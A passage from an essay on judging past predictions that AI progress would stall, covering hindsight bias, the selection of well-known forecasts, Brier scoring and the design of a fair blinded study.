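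Supporters can also deny that the critic made the broader claim at all. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu examined the forecasts of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry. Zitron said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not improve further for fundamental reasons. When people brought this up in online discussions, his defenders replied that he had never said it, while others said he was merely early.

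Narrowing a claim is sometimes fair, because people do write "computers" when they mean the computers they know. The best evidence that an author meant the narrower claim is that they wrote it down before the outcome was known, as Bar-Hillel did when he limited one of his claims to machines that cannot learn.

### Hindsight

Knowing how things turned out also changes how good a critic's reasons look. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described three experiments on this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 article. In one, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four outcomes, including a British victory and a stalemate without a peace settlement. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final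 sentence presenting a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of the four sentences were false.

Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. Reporting an outcome made it seem more likely every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats.

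Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, the average increase was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess how others who had not known the outcome had answered. In a related study, people made predictions before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall those predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred.

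Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a web page that tracks replications, lists one success with 890 people and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures that may be reports of the same experiment. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

A reader in 2026 knows that rule-based programs never learned to hold an ordinary conversation and that neural networks did, so Dreyfus's remarks about context look perceptive and his remarks about digital computers look rash. If no computer could hold a conversation yet, both might look like parts of one good argument. Muehlhauser, who was impressed by Dreyfus's report, admits that he will never know what it is like to read it unaware of what happened over the next 50 years.

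Hindsight has little effect on predictions with a clear measure, because it can't change whether a computer beat the world chess champion. It matters much more for vague predictions, where someone has to decide what the critic meant and whether the reasons were good. Most of the predictions in the table are at least partly vague.

### Which forecasts people collect

Well-known predictions are also a poor sample of everything people have predicted. Muehlhauser looked into one collection of 65 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups supplied 46 of the forecasts, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the rest, which seems to be a slip for 19.)

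Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, assembled the original collection. One of the 1990s futurists co-founded the institute, and its website LessWrong published most of Kruel's interviews. The contractors apparently collected many of the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, such as in machine learning, would have found quite different ones.

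These were forecasts of when AI would arrive, so they are not evidence about predictions that it would stall. But collecting stall predictions by looking for famous ones could easily produce a similarly skewed sample. Most early AI papers included no forecast of progress towards human-level AI, and Muehlhauser thinks that sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write one. Luu quotes the programmer Michał Zalewski, who argues that crisp, strong positions attract followers and nuanced ones mostly get no reaction. If so, the predictions people remember will also tend to be more sweeping than the ones they usually make.

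### Success rates and skill

Even a representative collection would not show whether critics were skilful unless someone compared their success rate with how often such predictions come true anyway. One way to do this is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

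In the earlier example, eight out of ten approaches stall. A critic who gives every approach a 95% chance of stalling scores 0.183. Someone who knows only that 80% of approaches stall, and so gives each one an 80% chance, does better, scoring 0.160. A third forecaster is the only one who can tell the approaches apart, giving 90% to the eight that stall and 40% to the two that don't, and scores 0.040.

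Patrick Levermore (2023) made a comparison of this sort in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. Experts had estimated when AI would manage various narrow tasks, and their median forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if they had expected each advance to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.27 if they had expected it sooner by the same factor. Their dates were therefore better than generally more pessimistic or more optimistic ones would have been.

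A low success rate can also be respectable if the predictions were of unlikely events. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the following year and grades them. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not, a success rate of 48% if the partly correct ones are not counted as successes. Most of them concerned unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. The State of AI Report points out that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

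Luu left out one of Zitron's predictions because it was too safe. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. Everyone expected the company to spend more than it earned, so one or the other would almost certainly happen, and OpenAI raised the money. A critic could add any number of such predictions and get an excellent average score while being wrong about everything people cared about.

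Stall predictions should be compared with how often approaches of a similar age, with similar recent progress, fail to reach a stated level within a stated time. Nobody seems to have worked out this rate. Without it, we can't tell whether the 25% of paradigm-bound predictions that held reflect good judgement or bad.

### A fair test

No published study seems to have classified stall predictions by scope and then scored them. Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims* (2026) came closest. It extracted 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and used Claude and ChatGPT to score them against the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims the evidence could settle, and his specific, technical claims did best. This is some support for the idea that narrower claims do better, although a specific claim about a flaw in an existing system is not a prediction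 that an approach will stall.

The verdicts are also uncertain because no person checked them. In a discussion reproduced on the site's front page, Goldblatt accepted that it was circular to have language models score claims about language models, and could only invite people to check the public data. Another participant suggested giving Marcus less credit for true claims he had used to support a false one. Luu's review covers only one critic. Luu started from a list that ChatGPT had compiled, then read the posts already knowing how events had turned out.

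A better study would choose its sources first, then collect every prediction of a limit in them, including forgotten ones. The sources could be, say, two newspapers, a computing magazine and the leading AI textbooks from 1960 to 2015. Researchers should also collect optimistic forecasts about the same tasks, to compare each critic with someone who disagreed at the time. Armstrong and colleagues describe a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave timelines. The other 162 might include some useful cases, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compiled this database too.

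Two people should then read each original passage separately and decide which systems it covers. Researchers should hide the author's name from them, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, because a forecaster's reputation affects how people judge the forecast. Fischhoff's results suggest that asking readers to ignore whether the prediction came true won't work, so the researchers have to hide that too. This is difficult with AI, since readers already know that computers can play chess. An editor could replace the names of tasks and approaches with letters, so that "no computer will play master chess" becomes "no computer will do task T". If the readers disagree about what "computer" covers, the prediction should stay in a separate group of ambiguous cases.

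Other people should judge the outcomes. They would see the task, the level and the deadline, but not the critic's name or the scope. They would record when a system first reached that level and how it worked. The researchers could then compare these findings with the scopes already on file, which would make it hard to redefine an approach after the event.

The judges should have no stake in the result. Kurzweil's admirers say his predictions were 86% accurate, but Luu scored the same predictions at 7%. Language models would be poor judges of an old prediction's scope, because their training data covers the history and they can probably infer what task T is.

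If two predictions have the same task, level and deadline, probability theory implies that the prediction that AI as a whole will stall can't be more likely to come true than the prediction that one approach will. Comparing how often each kind came true would measure the size of the gap. To learn whether critics of one approach are more skilful, researchers would have to compare each group with its own benchmark.

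Detecting a difference would also take many more cases. If 60% of predictions about a single approach come true and 40% of predictions about AI as a whole do, a study would need about 95 independent predictions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Predictions that failed because of the same breakthrough are not independent, so the study would need more than 95 of each kind if it included them.

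Researchers could hide the outcomes more easily if they started with predictions that nobody can score yet. *2025 in AI predictions* lists forecasts by critics and enthusiasts, including Marcus's forecast that humanoid household robots would be mostly demonstrations. Researchers could collect current stall predictions in the same way, publish a scope for each one now, and have other people score them in 2036.
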